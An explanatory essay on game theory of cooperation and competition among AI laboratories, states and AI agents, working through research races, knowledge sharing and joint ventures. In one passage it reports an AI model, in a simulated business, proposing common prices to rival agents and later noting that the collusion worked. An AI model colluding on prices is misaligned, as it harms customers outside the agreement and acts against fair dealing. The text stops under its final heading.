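# Whether self-interested AI agents and their developers cooperate under competition

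## What it means for rivals to cooperate for their own ends

Rivals cooperate for their own ends when each acts in a way that helps the other, and each does better by its own measure than if both had acted alone. Competing companies pool research, and hostile states trade scientific results or agree to limit their weapons. The same can happen in artificial intelligence (AI), among the companies that build the most capable systems, among the states where those companies work, and among AI systems that act with growing independence. Economists, political scientists and philosophers study such cases with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The question is when cooperation follows from the parties' own goals, without kindness or compulsion, and when competition destroys it.

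Suppose two laboratories are racing to build the same kind of AI system. One has found a way to train models with much less computing power, and the other has found a way to keep long training runs from failing. Either finding would save the other laboratory months of work, so a swap would speed up both. Will they trade if each would most like to receive the other's finding without sharing its own, and neither cares how the other fares?

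The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes an exchange with the same structure. Bill owns a blue cap but prefers red, and Rose owns a red cap but prefers blue. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, a swap leaves each with 2, and keeping their own caps leaves each with 1. Someone who keeps a cap and receives the other has 3, and someone who gives a cap away for nothing has 0. Whatever Rose does, Bill gains by keeping his cap, and the same is true for Rose, so they may well end with 1 each when both could have had 2. Unlike someone who gives away a cap, a laboratory that shares a finding still has it, but loses part of its advantage over a rival. The size of that loss depends on how much the winner of the race gains.

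### Self-interest, and what cooperation is not

A self-interested agent acts only for its own goals and gives the goals of others no weight for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines an agent's utility as whatever its behaviour suggests it consistently acts to make more likely. A person, a bee, a firm or a country can be an agent under this definition, and calling it one implies nothing about its feelings or inner motives.

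Pursuing one's own ends need not be selfish in the everyday sense. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each values clean streets in its own town at 3 units per dollar and presumably places no value on clean streets in the other town. If both give to the climate, each fund counts 40,000 units of good done. If both clean their own streets, each counts 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first counts 50,000 and the other 20,000. Each fund therefore does better by cleaning streets whatever the other does, but both do worse than if both had given to the climate. Two laboratories that each sincerely want to benefit humanity, but trust only themselves to do it, could face the same problem.

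Cooperation of this kind differs from the pursuit of a shared goal, one of several things it is easily confused with. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that two parties who want the same prize do not have the same goal if only one can win it. Teammates who win or lose together do share a goal, but they can still fail if they lack a common plan. In one of that report's experiments, two language models trained on the driving rules of different countries had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without the special training, although their interests did not conflict. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) uses another traffic example to distinguish coordination from cooperation. Drivers coordinate when they settle which side of the road to use, and they cooperate when they keep to that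 side even though swerving out to overtake would sometimes benefit them.

Altruistic laboratories would also exchange the two findings, because each would want its rival to succeed even if it got nothing in return. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) distinguishes such inherent concern for others from conditions that let people align their individual goals, and only those conditions are at issue here.

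Enforcement is a harder case, because someone who keeps a promise for fear of punishment is also acting from self-interest. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, thought that people who might cheat one another could cooperate only under a government strong enough to punish every broken promise. The important question for rivals in AI is whether they can cooperate without an outside enforcer, since no government has authority over both the United States and China, and courts will not enforce every bargain that two companies might want to make.

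Finally, collusion is cooperation that harms someone outside the agreement, usually in secret. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common price levels to rival agents in a simulated business and later noted that its price coordination had worked. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites the case as an example of collusion between AI agents. A price ring and a research exchange can look identical to their members, who all gain and may all be tempted to cheat, but the price ring harms outsiders. If two AI companies agree to slow down, they may protect the public from an accident, or they may only save themselves the cost of competing.

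### Who cooperates, and over what

States, companies and AI systems all fit the definition of a self-interested agent, though imperfectly. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, take a state's interests to be mainly survival, prosperity and its position among other states. They concede that a state's policy results from struggles among many people inside it, and that a government facing an election every four years may act against the country's long-term interest. Companies pursue profit, market position and whatever mission their founders and staff believe in.

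With AI systems, even the boundary of the "self" is uncertain. An AI agent usually acts for a person or firm, so its goals may be theirs, or it may have picked up goals in training that its owner never intended. Developers can also copy software, and Conitzer and Oesterheld note that an agent may face a near-copy of itself that works for someone else. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* leaves open whether such agents will, or should, draw a strict line between themselves and others.

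The cooperation takes two forms, sharing and restraint. Sharing means giving a rival a research result that it can use. Restraint means moving more slowly or carefully than one could, expecting rivals to do the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites several recent texts on restraint, including "Pacing the frontier", a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026.

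The two forms of cooperation can work against each other, because sharing usually speeds up every laboratory while restraint slows them all. A laboratory can benefit from a rival's finding even when there is no danger, but it has little reason to join in holding back unless speed threatens it with some loss, such as a disaster that would hit all competitors alike. It can also at least test whether a finding it receives works, but if it agrees to slow down, it may not learn for months that its rival never did.

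### Four payoffs and the games they make

Game theorists predict where such situations settle by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues explain it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Whichever shop one friend is at, the other does best to go there too, so there are two equilibria. The friends cannot tell from the theory which one they will reach. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. In the example of the caps, when both players keep what they have, neither can gain by giving alone.

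In the simplest games, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, where defecting here means withholding a finding or racing ahead. If the players are in matching positions, four payoffs describe the game. Each player gets the reward (R) if both cooperate and the punishment (P) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation (T) and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff (S). The ranking of these four payoffs determines which game the rivals are in.

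| Game | T | R | P | S | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | One defects and the other gives way |
| Harmony | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both cooperate |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom does better by confessing, whether or not the other confesses. In the table, which uses Conitzer and Oesterheld's numbers for this game, a player facing a cooperator gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and a player facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each player therefore does better by defecting in either case, so both defect and get 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

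In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the table's payoffs, which come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3, so neither hunter gains by deserting a partner who stays. But each hunter may doubt that the other will stay. A hunter who thinks the partner will stay with probability p expects 4p from the stag and a certain 3 from the hare, so the stag is the better choice only if p is above three quarters. If the hunter thinks the partner is as likely to leave as to stay, the sensible choice is the hare, and a partner who reasons the same way will also choose it.

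In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives it the payoffs shown above. The worst result comes when neither swerves, so a player who is sure the other will not swerve does best to swerve. Each player therefore has an interest in looking reckless, so that the other will swerve.

Harmony involves no dilemma, because cooperation beats defection whatever the other player does. The table's numbers follow one of the two orders that *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) lists for this game. A laboratory would be playing Harmony if it gained by giving its finding away even when it got nothing back.

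Two payoff comparisons distinguish these games. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) calls them greed, where defecting against a cooperator yields more than cooperating (T > R), and fear, where defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both, the stag hunt only fear, chicken only greed, and harmony neither. Good information about a rival's intentions can remove fear, but greed remains unless something lowers the profit from cheating.

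All of this assumes that both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but sometimes they don't. In a race game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Two unsafe players do better in any single round than two safe ones, which game theorists call deadlock. The game becomes a dilemma only because unsafe play builds up a risk of disaster over the whole race. Once the maximum risk exceeds about 13 percent, two players who are always safe can expect a higher total than two who are always unsafe.

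Researchers disagree about which game describes the race to build advanced AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is each side's best choice. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous to everyone that it is a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues argue that the answer depends on quantities such as the harm from losing control of the technology and the size of the winner's advantage. Their approach seems better, because the disagreement about which game applies is really about the payoffs.

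The rivals' payoffs need not match, either. Suppose that the follower in a race has both greed and fear, while the leader has only fear. The follower will defect whatever the leader does. The leader would cooperate if it expected the follower to do the same, but if it knows the follower will defect, it will defect too, to avoid the sucker's payoff. Both then end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The leader would cooperate alone only if it thought being overtaken was less bad than a race between two reckless competitors, a case that Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

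### When a threat is credible

Taking turns may not solve the laboratories' problem, for a reason the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume explained. Two farmers, one with corn ripe today and the other with corn ripe tomorrow, would both profit by helping each other. But the farmer who is helped first has nothing more to gain by returning the help. The other foresees this and refuses to begin, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". A laboratory asked to send its finding first has the same reason to refuse. In a stag hunt, by contrast, taking turns does solve the problem, because once the first player has done its part, the second does best to follow.

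A threat can keep the second laboratory honest only if it is credible, meaning that the first laboratory would carry it out when the time came and the second believes so. Suppose the first laboratory threatens to publish all its secrets if it gets nothing in return. Publishing after being cheated would only deepen its own loss, so its rival can ignore the threat. A threat to send nothing more is far easier to believe, since the cheated laboratory loses little by stopping, but this threat can work only if the two expect to deal with each other again.

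Parties can make a doubtful threat believable by acting in advance. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, discusses people who bring baseless lawsuits in the hope of a settlement. They pay their legal costs early, so carrying on costs them little more and the defendant has a reason to settle. A more drastic method is to remove one's own way out, as the Spanish conqueror Cortez did when he burned his ships on landing in Mexico, in view of the Aztecs, so that his soldiers had to fight. Hammond and colleagues call a step that makes backing out impossible or damaging a commitment, and they warn that it can serve extortion as well as cooperation. Commitments can also cause harm by accident. The Soviet Union built an automated system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were incapacitated. The threat was believable because hardly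 anyone could have stopped the retaliation, even if a false alarm had triggered it.

Any proposal that rivals share a finding or slow down together therefore raises two questions. Would each party be better off than if neither cooperated? And would either gain more by breaking the agreement while the other kept it?

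## When sharing a finding pays in a single race

Rivals' temptation to withhold a finding depends on what they stand to win and what each loses while waiting for a result. The numbers in the following example are invented and are not estimates for any real race.

### Two equal rivals

The two laboratories from earlier, A and B, each have a finding the other could use. Nobody knows when either will succeed, so the example treats success as random. A laboratory without its rival's finding succeeds at a rate of 1 per year, so it would need a year on average. With the finding, its rate is 2 per year, and it would need six months on average. The race ends at the first success. The winner receives a prize worth 12 and the loser receives nothing, so the winner's margin (G), how much more the winner gains than the loser, is 12. Until the race ends, each laboratory also incurs a delay cost (c) of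 3 per year.

In a race of this kind, a laboratory's chance of winning is its own rate divided by the sum of both rates, and the average length of the race is 1 divided by the same sum. Its expected payoff is its chance of winning times G, minus the average length times c:

(own rate × G − c) / (sum of both rates)

Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, use this formula for two firms racing to develop a new product.

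If neither laboratory shares, both work at rate 1 and each expects (12 − 3)/2 = 4.5. If both share, both work at rate 2 and each expects (24 − 3)/4 = 5.25. If only B shares, A works at rate 2 and B at rate 1, so A expects (24 − 3)/3 = 7 and B expects (12 − 3)/3 = 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by withholding whether B shares (7 against 5.25) or withholds (4.5 against 3). The same is true for B, so both withhold and each expects 4.5, less than the 5.25 each would expect if both shared.

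Sharing a finding ends the race sooner, which saves delay costs (the speed effect), but it also makes the competitor more likely to win (the rivalry effect). If A shares and B withholds, the average race shortens from six months to four, which saves A 0.5. But A's chance of winning falls from one half to one third, which lowers its expected winnings by 2, so A loses 1.5 overall. If both share, the two rivalry effects cancel, and the average race shortens from six months to three, which saves each laboratory 0.75.

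That saving is a quarter of the delay cost however large the prize is, but the gain from cheating grows with the prize. If G were 120 instead of 12, both laboratories would still gain only 0.75 by exchanging their findings, but each could gain 19.75 by taking the other's finding and withholding its own.

### When the loser gets something too

In many races the loser also gets something, such as a smaller share of the market. Both laboratories then get at least the loser's prize and compete only for the difference between that and the winner's prize. The formula still works if G stands for this difference and the loser's prize is added to every payoff.

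A laboratory can gain by helping its rival win if G is small enough. For each year the race continues, A pays c and expects to win its own rate times G. If the expected winnings are less than c, A is better off when the race ends soon, even if B wins, so A gains by sharing its finding. If they are more than c, A loses by making B faster, because B may end the race before A can win it.

A's own rate depends on what B does. If B withholds, A works at rate 1 and gains by giving if G is less than c. If B shares, A works at rate 2 and gains by giving only if G is less than c/2, since a laboratory with a better chance of winning has more to lose by helping its rival. This produces three ranges:

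- If G is at most c/2, sharing is the best choice whatever the rival does, which makes the game harmony. (At exactly c/2, a laboratory whose rival shares does equally well either way.)
- If G is between c/2 and c, the game is chicken, so one laboratory withholds and the other shares.
- If G is above c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

With a winner's prize of 12 and a delay cost of 3, the payoffs are as follows.

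| Loser's prize | G | Both share | Neither shares | Only the rival shares | Only this laboratory shares | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 5.25 | 4.5 | 7 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 2 | 10.25 | 9.5 | 10.33 | 9.67 | Chicken |
| 11 | 1 | 10.75 | 10 | 10.67 | 10.33 | Harmony |

The two lower rows make sense only if a laboratory cannot escape the delay cost by giving up. If c were just wages and computing bills, a laboratory with so little to gain from winning would do better to stop work and wait for the loser's prize. The cost must come from the delay itself, as it does when two countries both lose output every month until somebody finds a vaccine.

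In at least one field of science, the team that loses a race still receives much of the credit, though economists have often assumed that the winner takes everything. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examined 1,611 races between teams that had independently worked out the structure of the same biological molecule. The losing team's paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winner's, or 44 percent of the two papers' total. Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who expected the loser to receive 59 percent fewer.

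Such a mistake could change whether the laboratories share. If 21 percent of a prize of 12 were at stake in the example, G would be about 2.5, and at least one laboratory would have a reason to share. If the laboratories believed that 59 percent was at stake, G would seem to be about 7 and neither would share. Rivals in any race can only act on the margin they believe is at stake, though these percentages describe citations rather than profits, and the delay cost in the example is invented.

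Nobody has measured the margin for AI companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies using assumed numbers. Arriving first improves a company's odds of becoming the market leader but doesn't guarantee it. Each company keeps a base value as long as no catastrophe occurs, and the market leader also gains a prize worth three times as much. A company that arrives a year before two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time. Ignoring discounting and the risk of catastrophe, it can expect about 2.65 times the base value, and each rival about 1.67 times. A year's lead is therefore worth about one base value, compared with three in a winner-takes-all race. Sharing can reduce the margin further. If every company in the model published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would have the same chance of the prize.

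### Paying for a finding

Suppose now that only one laboratory has a useful finding. This leader works at rate 2 and its follower at rate 1. With the prize at 12 and the delay cost at 3, the leader expects 7 if it withholds the finding, and the follower expects 3. If the leader shares the finding for free, both expect 5.25. Sharing therefore lowers the leader's expected payoff by 1.75 and raises the follower's by 2.25, so both are better off if the follower pays the leader a fee between those amounts.

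Kim and Poggi assume that the leader holds a patent and makes a final offer that the follower can only accept or reject. The leader then charges the full 2.25 and ends with 7.5, more than it could get by withholding, while the follower still has 3. If the two had equal bargaining power, they might settle on a fee of 2, which would leave the leader with 7.25 and the follower with 3.25.

The extra 0.5 that they divide comes entirely from the speed effect, which shortens the average race from four months to three, so it stays the same when the prize grows. With a prize of 120, the leader would lose 19.75 by giving the finding away and the follower would gain 20.25. They could still agree on a fee, but the leader would be risking almost 20 for a gain of at most 0.5. Even at the highest fee the follower would accept, the leader would have to be about 98 percent sure of being paid, compared with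 78 percent when the prize was 12. A small doubt about payment is therefore enough to prevent a deal when the prize is large, and Kim and Poggi find that firms may then prefer to conceal that they have a finding at all.

Payment can also make an exchange worthwhile for both laboratories when their findings are not equally useful. Suppose that A's finding would raise B's rate to 3, while B's finding would raise A's rate only to 1.5. With the prize at 12 again, A would expect 3.33 after a swap and B would expect 7.33. A expects 4.5 without an exchange, so it would refuse even if it were certain that B would share its finding in return. But the swap raises their combined payoff from 9 to 10.67, so both would gain if B also paid A, say, 2.

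These fees assume that the buyer cannot use the finding without paying. A patent can ensure this, but a laboratory that relies only on secrecy to protect a training method loses that protection when it explains the method. According to *NDAI Agreements* (2025), a buyer will not invest in an idea without learning enough to judge its quality, but once the seller has revealed the idea, the buyer can renegotiate and take it for less than it is worth. A buyer who pays first risks getting a useless finding.

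### Binding both sides in advance

Rivals can try to remove the temptation by forming a research joint venture, an agreement to do some research together or pool its results while still competing in the market. In the worked example, a binding agreement to exchange findings would rule out the payoffs of 7 and 3. Each laboratory would choose between 5.25 with the agreement and 4.5 without it, so both would sign.

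The difficulty is writing terms that make members reveal what they know. Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington (1991), in *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures*, mention the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a joint venture that American firms formed in 1982. Its founders were at first reluctant to send it their best researchers. In the paper's model, firms agree on the terms before any of them learns how much it knows compared with the others. Each then decides how much to disclose, does further research separately, and competes in the market. A firm can hide knowledge but cannot pretend to have more than it has.

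The venture has to reward the firm that discloses most. If the reward comes only from licence fees on later successes, the firms that received the knowledge may put in too little effort, because they will have to hand over much of what they earn, and the firm that supplied it may put in too much. An entry fee avoids this because each receiving firm pays the supplier before joining the race, and the amount does not depend on its later profits. Bhattacharya and colleagues show that with an entry fee, a suitable licence fee and a limit on the number of racers, a venture can always achieve both full disclosure and the best level of effort. Without entry fees, it can sometimes still do so, for example if there are enough competitors or success is likely enough.

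This solution needs an impartial overseer who can certify which firm disclosed the most, but some of what partners teach each other is too hard to identify for any contract to cover. *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2020) discusses Nypro, a manufacturer that worked with Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, on moulds for disposable contact lenses. Senior managers at Nypro opposed merging the two engineering teams more closely because they worried that Vistakon would learn enough about Nypro's methods to develop an alternative or force down Nypro's prices.

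An invented example shows how unequal learning can stop an alliance. Two partners would each spend 2 on sharing knowledge for a project worth 10. The first would learn enough to leave and make 7 alone, while the second would make nothing alone. Finishing together therefore adds 3, and if they split that equally, the first gets 8.5 and the second 1.5. The second partner foresees that 1.5 will not cover the 2 it would spend, so it refuses to share. If the first partner limits its learning so that it could make only 4 alone, the split becomes 7 and 3, both partners cover their costs, and the project goes ahead. Arora and colleagues suggest that this may explain why firms such as Intel, Toyota and Cisco appear to have set up internal barriers that restrict what they learn from partners.

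Joint ventures can also save money by avoiding repeated work, which is called the duplication effect. *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2024) models two firms that choose among many research projects, only one of which will succeed. Firms working separately may both pay for the same failed projects. A joint venture pays for each project once and can spend the savings on projects that neither firm would have tried alone.

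But members of a joint venture give up the chance to be the only firm with the new technology. Brunner and colleagues find that if competition is mild, a joint venture makes innovation more likely, because both firms can profit from the same discovery. If competition is intense, a shared discovery is worth much less to a firm than one it has alone, and the venture may try fewer projects than the two firms would separately. In that case, the venture makes innovation more likely only if borrowing is expensive enough for the savings to matter. Some ventures are profitable for their members even though they reduce the chance of a discovery.

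The records of real ventures suggest that direct competitors remain wary of each other even after they sign a research agreement. Majewski, in *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, studied the contracts of 142 ventures that registered with the United States government in return for lower damages if they were found to have broken antitrust law. Members that competed in the same market were more likely to hire an outside organisation to do the research, which let them share the cost without showing each other how they worked. Only about 15 percent of registered ventures submitted their contracts, so the sample may not be typical. Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, found a similar pattern in Japanese government-sponsored consortia, whose results they measured using patents. Consortia did better when their members had more to learn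 from each other, and somewhat worse when the members were close competitors.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may also deter AI companies from working together on safety, even where the work would be lawful. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Until companies know the answer, they may avoid the binding agreements that would best protect each of them from being cheated.

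### Giving technology to a rival for nothing

The worked example holds the prize fixed, but sharing can shrink it. A winner whose rival has the same knowledge may keep its lead for only a few months. If an exchange cut the winner's prize from 12 to less than 10.5 and the loser still got nothing, each laboratory's expected payoff would fall below the 4.5 it gets when both keep their secrets. Both would then prefer not to exchange, so there would be no dilemma.

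Sharing can also make the market more profitable. Chen and Zeng (2026), in *Voluntary Technology Sharing to Rivals*, analyse a firm that can give a competitor the technology for a new product. The competitor then sells both its old product and the new one, and cutting the old product's price would draw customers away from the new one. It may therefore keep the old product's price higher, so the sharing firm faces less price competition. The sharing firm can then earn more than if it had kept the technology to itself, even without receiving a fee or technology in return.

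Chen and Zeng find that the gift is generally profitable for the giver only if customers value the new product neither too little nor too much. A product of little value does not compete with the rival's old one, so the rival has no reason to change its prices, while a product of high value takes too many customers from the giver. The result concerns firms that already sell competing products. It would not carry over to laboratories racing for one large prize, where a gift mainly helps the rival win.

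In a race, sharing a finding could still help the giver if it led the rival to do less research of its own. *Some like it free* argues that some innovators reveal technology so that their rivals will wait and imitate it instead of investing in innovation at the same time. In the worked example, receiving a finding always makes a laboratory faster. If the laboratory instead stopped its own search to wait for the next finding, its rate would fall and the giver would be more likely to win.

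Customers may not share in these gains. In Chen and Zeng's model, consumers benefit from the new product only if they place a low value on the existing one. Bhargava and three co-authors studied firms that share data with competitors. In describing their research, UC Davis warns that the resulting softer competition can raise prices and reduce innovation.

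## Why sharing changes as the finish approaches

Laboratories in a long project decide many times whether to share, rather than once as in a single race, and partners who trade early results freely may refuse to share the last one. This may be because late results are worth more or are easier to copy. But Erkal and Minehart (2008), in *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development*, show that partners can have reason to stop sharing even when every stage is equally hard and its results are equally easy to protect.

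### A race in stages

In the model, two firms each work through a project of N stages in order, and a firm earns nothing until it has finished them all. As in the single race, success is random, and a firm's chance of completing its current stage at any moment does not depend on how long it has been trying. Research costs each firm a fixed amount (c) per year, and both firms value early income more than late income. A firm may quit but cannot return.

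Whenever one firm is ahead, it can offer the follower the results of a stage for a fee. As with the licence in the single race, the leader makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer and keeps the whole gain from sharing, so the firms share whenever doing so raises their combined profit. Each firm can see how far the other has got but cannot copy its results, and courts enforce the contracts. The first firm to finish earns a monopoly income (M) per year until the other finishes. After that, each earns a smaller duopoly income (D) per year.

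Erkal and Minehart (2014), in *Optimal Technology Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of R&D*, trace the firms' decisions to the balance of the speed, duplication and rivalry effects. The rivalry effect here is that sharing a stage shortens the leader's lead, and so reduces its time alone in the market. Because all the stages are alike, any change in the balance during the project must come from the distance to the finish.

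### When the follower will stay in the race

Suppose the project has two stages, and each takes a firm two years on average. Research costs each firm 1 per year, and the firms discount future income at 10 percent a year. A firm alone in the market earns 10 per year, and two firms earn 3 each. These numbers are again invented.

Near the finish, the leader has completed both stages and the follower has one left. If the leader sells its last stage, the firms immediately start earning a combined 6 per year. If it refuses, it earns 10 per year while the follower spends 1, for a combined 9 until the follower finishes. The leader therefore keeps the stage. In general, the firms share the last stage only if 2D is greater than M − c.

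Now suppose that the leader has finished one stage and the follower none. The leader has a 75 percent chance of reaching the market first if it withholds the stage, and a 50 percent chance if it shares. Sharing reduces the combined profit if the leader still finishes first, because the follower then arrives sooner and ends the monopoly. But if the follower finishes first, sharing has brought forward the day when somebody starts earning 10 per year. The firms share if

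w(M + c) + (1 − w)(2D − (M − c)) > 0

where w = ((s + r)/(2s + r))², s is the rate of success and r is the discount rate. The weight w reflects the chance that the follower finishes first, and counts early income more heavily. Here it is about 0.3, and the left side comes to about 1.2, so the firms share. Sharing the first stage raises their combined expected profit from 55.7 to 57.3, while sharing the last would lower it from 65 to 60. At the last stage w is zero, because the leader has already finished, and only the loss remains.

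The same happens more gradually in a longer project. In a ten-stage project, a firm with a one-stage lead has a 59 percent chance of finishing first when it has completed one stage, 75 percent when it has one stage left, and 100 percent when it has finished. The leader therefore loses more expected monopoly profit by sharing a stage as the finish approaches, although the follower saves the same amount of research each time.

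If the firms expect to share the last stage, they have even more reason to share the first. Neither will ever be alone in the market, so early sharing has no rivalry effect and saves time and money. Impatient firms also have more reason to share early, because they care mostly about the near future and want somebody to reach the market soon.

Erkal and Minehart prove that in projects of two or three stages, firms never become more willing to share as they progress, provided that no follower ever quits. For projects of up to 20 stages, they checked this only numerically, in a simplified case where the firms never share again later. The result also applies only to comparisons between leads of equal size. In a three-stage project, the firms may share when the leader has finished two stages and the follower one, but not when the follower has finished none, because the leader then has more monopoly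 profit to lose.

People in laboratory experiments behave in much the same way. *An Experimental Analysis of Dynamic Incentives to Share Knowledge* (Deck and Erkal, 2009) tested a modified version of the model. When profits were high enough to keep lagging firms in the race, participants cooperated less as they advanced and as monopoly became more attractive.

*When Goliath Shares with David* (Ganglmair and Holcomb, 2026) describes another experiment, in which one player began with more ideas than the other and decided whether to share them, after which the two took turns sharing new ideas. The player with more ideas opened the exchange 94.7 percent of the time in the comparison group, but 64.4 percent of the time when the initial gap was so large that theory predicted a refusal. The gap mainly deterred people who were reluctant to share in general. Once an exchange had begun, the initial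 gap did not predict whether anyone would break it off.

### When the follower may give up

The pattern can reverse if a firm that falls far behind drops out. Suppose the other numbers stay the same, but competition is so intense that two firms in the market would earn only 0.4 each, while a firm alone would earn 1.5.

Once its rival has finished, a follower with one stage left would continue, since it expects to make 1.67 after its remaining costs. A follower with both stages left would expect to lose about 0.28, so it would quit and leave the leader with a permanent monopoly. A leader that has just completed the first stage therefore has a strong reason to withhold it, because there is an even chance that it will complete the second stage before the follower completes the first, and the follower will then quit. Withholding the first stage gives the firms a combined expected profit of 7.5,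 compared with 5.5 if they share it.

If the follower catches up instead, the leader loses its chance to make it quit. Whichever firm then finishes first faces a rival that has only one stage left and will not quit. Without sharing, the firm that finished would earn 1.5 per year while its rival spent 1, for a combined 0.5. Sharing immediately raises the combined figure to 0.8, so the firms share the last stage even though they refused to share the first.

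The two examples differ in what a leader can gain by withholding. If the follower will stay regardless, the leader gains only some extra time alone, and this gain becomes more certain near the finish. If the follower might quit, the leader can gain a permanent monopoly, but only while the follower has enough work left to make quitting sensible. The table shows how the pattern depends on income, with all other numbers fixed.

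| Income of one firm alone | Income of each of two firms | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | Shared | Shared |
| 10 | 3 | Shared | Withheld |
| 14 | 3 | Withheld | Withheld |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | Withheld | Shared |

Intense competition does not always have this result. Erkal and Minehart mention winner-takes-all markets as an example of markets where followers drop out, but they find that firms in a pure winner-takes-all race do share the first stage. Whoever finishes second will quit, so the first to finish gets a monopoly whether or not the firms share. Their combined profit is highest when one of them finishes as soon as possible, and the fee compensates the leader for its reduced chance of winning. A leader may even share to keep a follower from quitting, since two firms working on the next stage will probably complete it sooner than one. The reversal requires a market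 in which a firm gives up when it is far behind but not when it is close.

Some evidence suggests that competition discourages those who fall behind. In laboratory experiments on step-by-step innovation, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, 2014) increased competition by reducing the profits of firms with equal technology. Participants who were level with their rivals then invested more in research, while those who were behind invested less, especially when they had little time left. Those who were behind did not necessarily quit, but a leader who expects a rival to reduce its efforts has a similar reason not to share as one who expects a rival to quit.

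### Hiding a faster route

Firms in Erkal and Minehart's model always know who is ahead, but Kim and Poggi consider firms that can make a breakthrough without their rivals noticing. In their model, two firms race for a single prize and divide their effort between a slow route they already know and a search for a faster technology. COVID-19 vaccine developers faced such a choice. Oxford-AstraZeneca used viral vectors, a method others had used in earlier outbreaks, while Moderna used messenger RNA, which nobody had yet put to practical use.

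Suppose that, on average, the slow route takes 12 months, finding the faster technology takes 6, and finishing with it takes another 2. Both firms begin by searching, because 8 months is shorter than 12. Then firm A finds the technology. If firm B learns of this, it knows that A will probably finish soon. If B keeps searching, it has a one-in-four chance of finding the technology before A finishes, and would then be in an even race, so it wins one time in eight. If it switches to the slow route, it wins one time in seven, so it switches. If B doesn't learn of A's discovery, it keeps searching.

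B cannot infer much from A's silence. A firm with the fast technology would probably have finished already, so while the race continues, B never puts the chance that A has it above one-third.

A can patent the technology and offer B a licence. But a patent is public, so B will now switch to the slow route if it refuses the offer. Disclosure alone therefore raises the payoff B can expect without a licence, so A has to lower its fee.

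Whether A still gains depends on the prize. With the prize of 12 and the yearly cost of 3 from the single race, patenting and licensing the technology ends the race sooner and saves the two firms 0.375 in total. Knowing about A's discovery raises B's expected payoff without a licence from 1.06 to 1.29. A gains more from the saving than it loses in bargaining, so it expects 10.21 by disclosing and 10.06 by hiding. If the prize is 120, the firms still save only 0.375, but B's expected payoff without a licence rises by 2.15. A then expects 102.8 by disclosing and 104.6 by hiding.

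These figures assume that both firms have strong prior-use rights, which let a firm keep using a technology it developed in secret before another firm patented it. Without these rights, a firm that hides its discovery could lose the use of it if a rival makes the same discovery and patents it. Filing first could also shut out a rival that already has the technology in secret. Strong prior-use rights remove both reasons to file. In the example, the firms disclose at any prize if prior-use claims succeed no more than 80 percent of the time. If the claims always succeed, the firms prefer to hide once the prize exceeds about 6.8 times the yearly cost.

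Kim and Poggi find that very large prizes can slow innovation by leading a firm to keep a new technology secret. Its rival then works without the technology and also wastes time looking for it when the slow route would serve it better. This problem disappears if both firms can see each other's progress, because the first to find a patentable technology can't keep it secret and so always patents and licenses it.

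Uncertainty about how hard the research is can also end disclosure. In the two-stage race modeled in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), no firm discloses an intermediate success after a certain point.

### Where real partners stop

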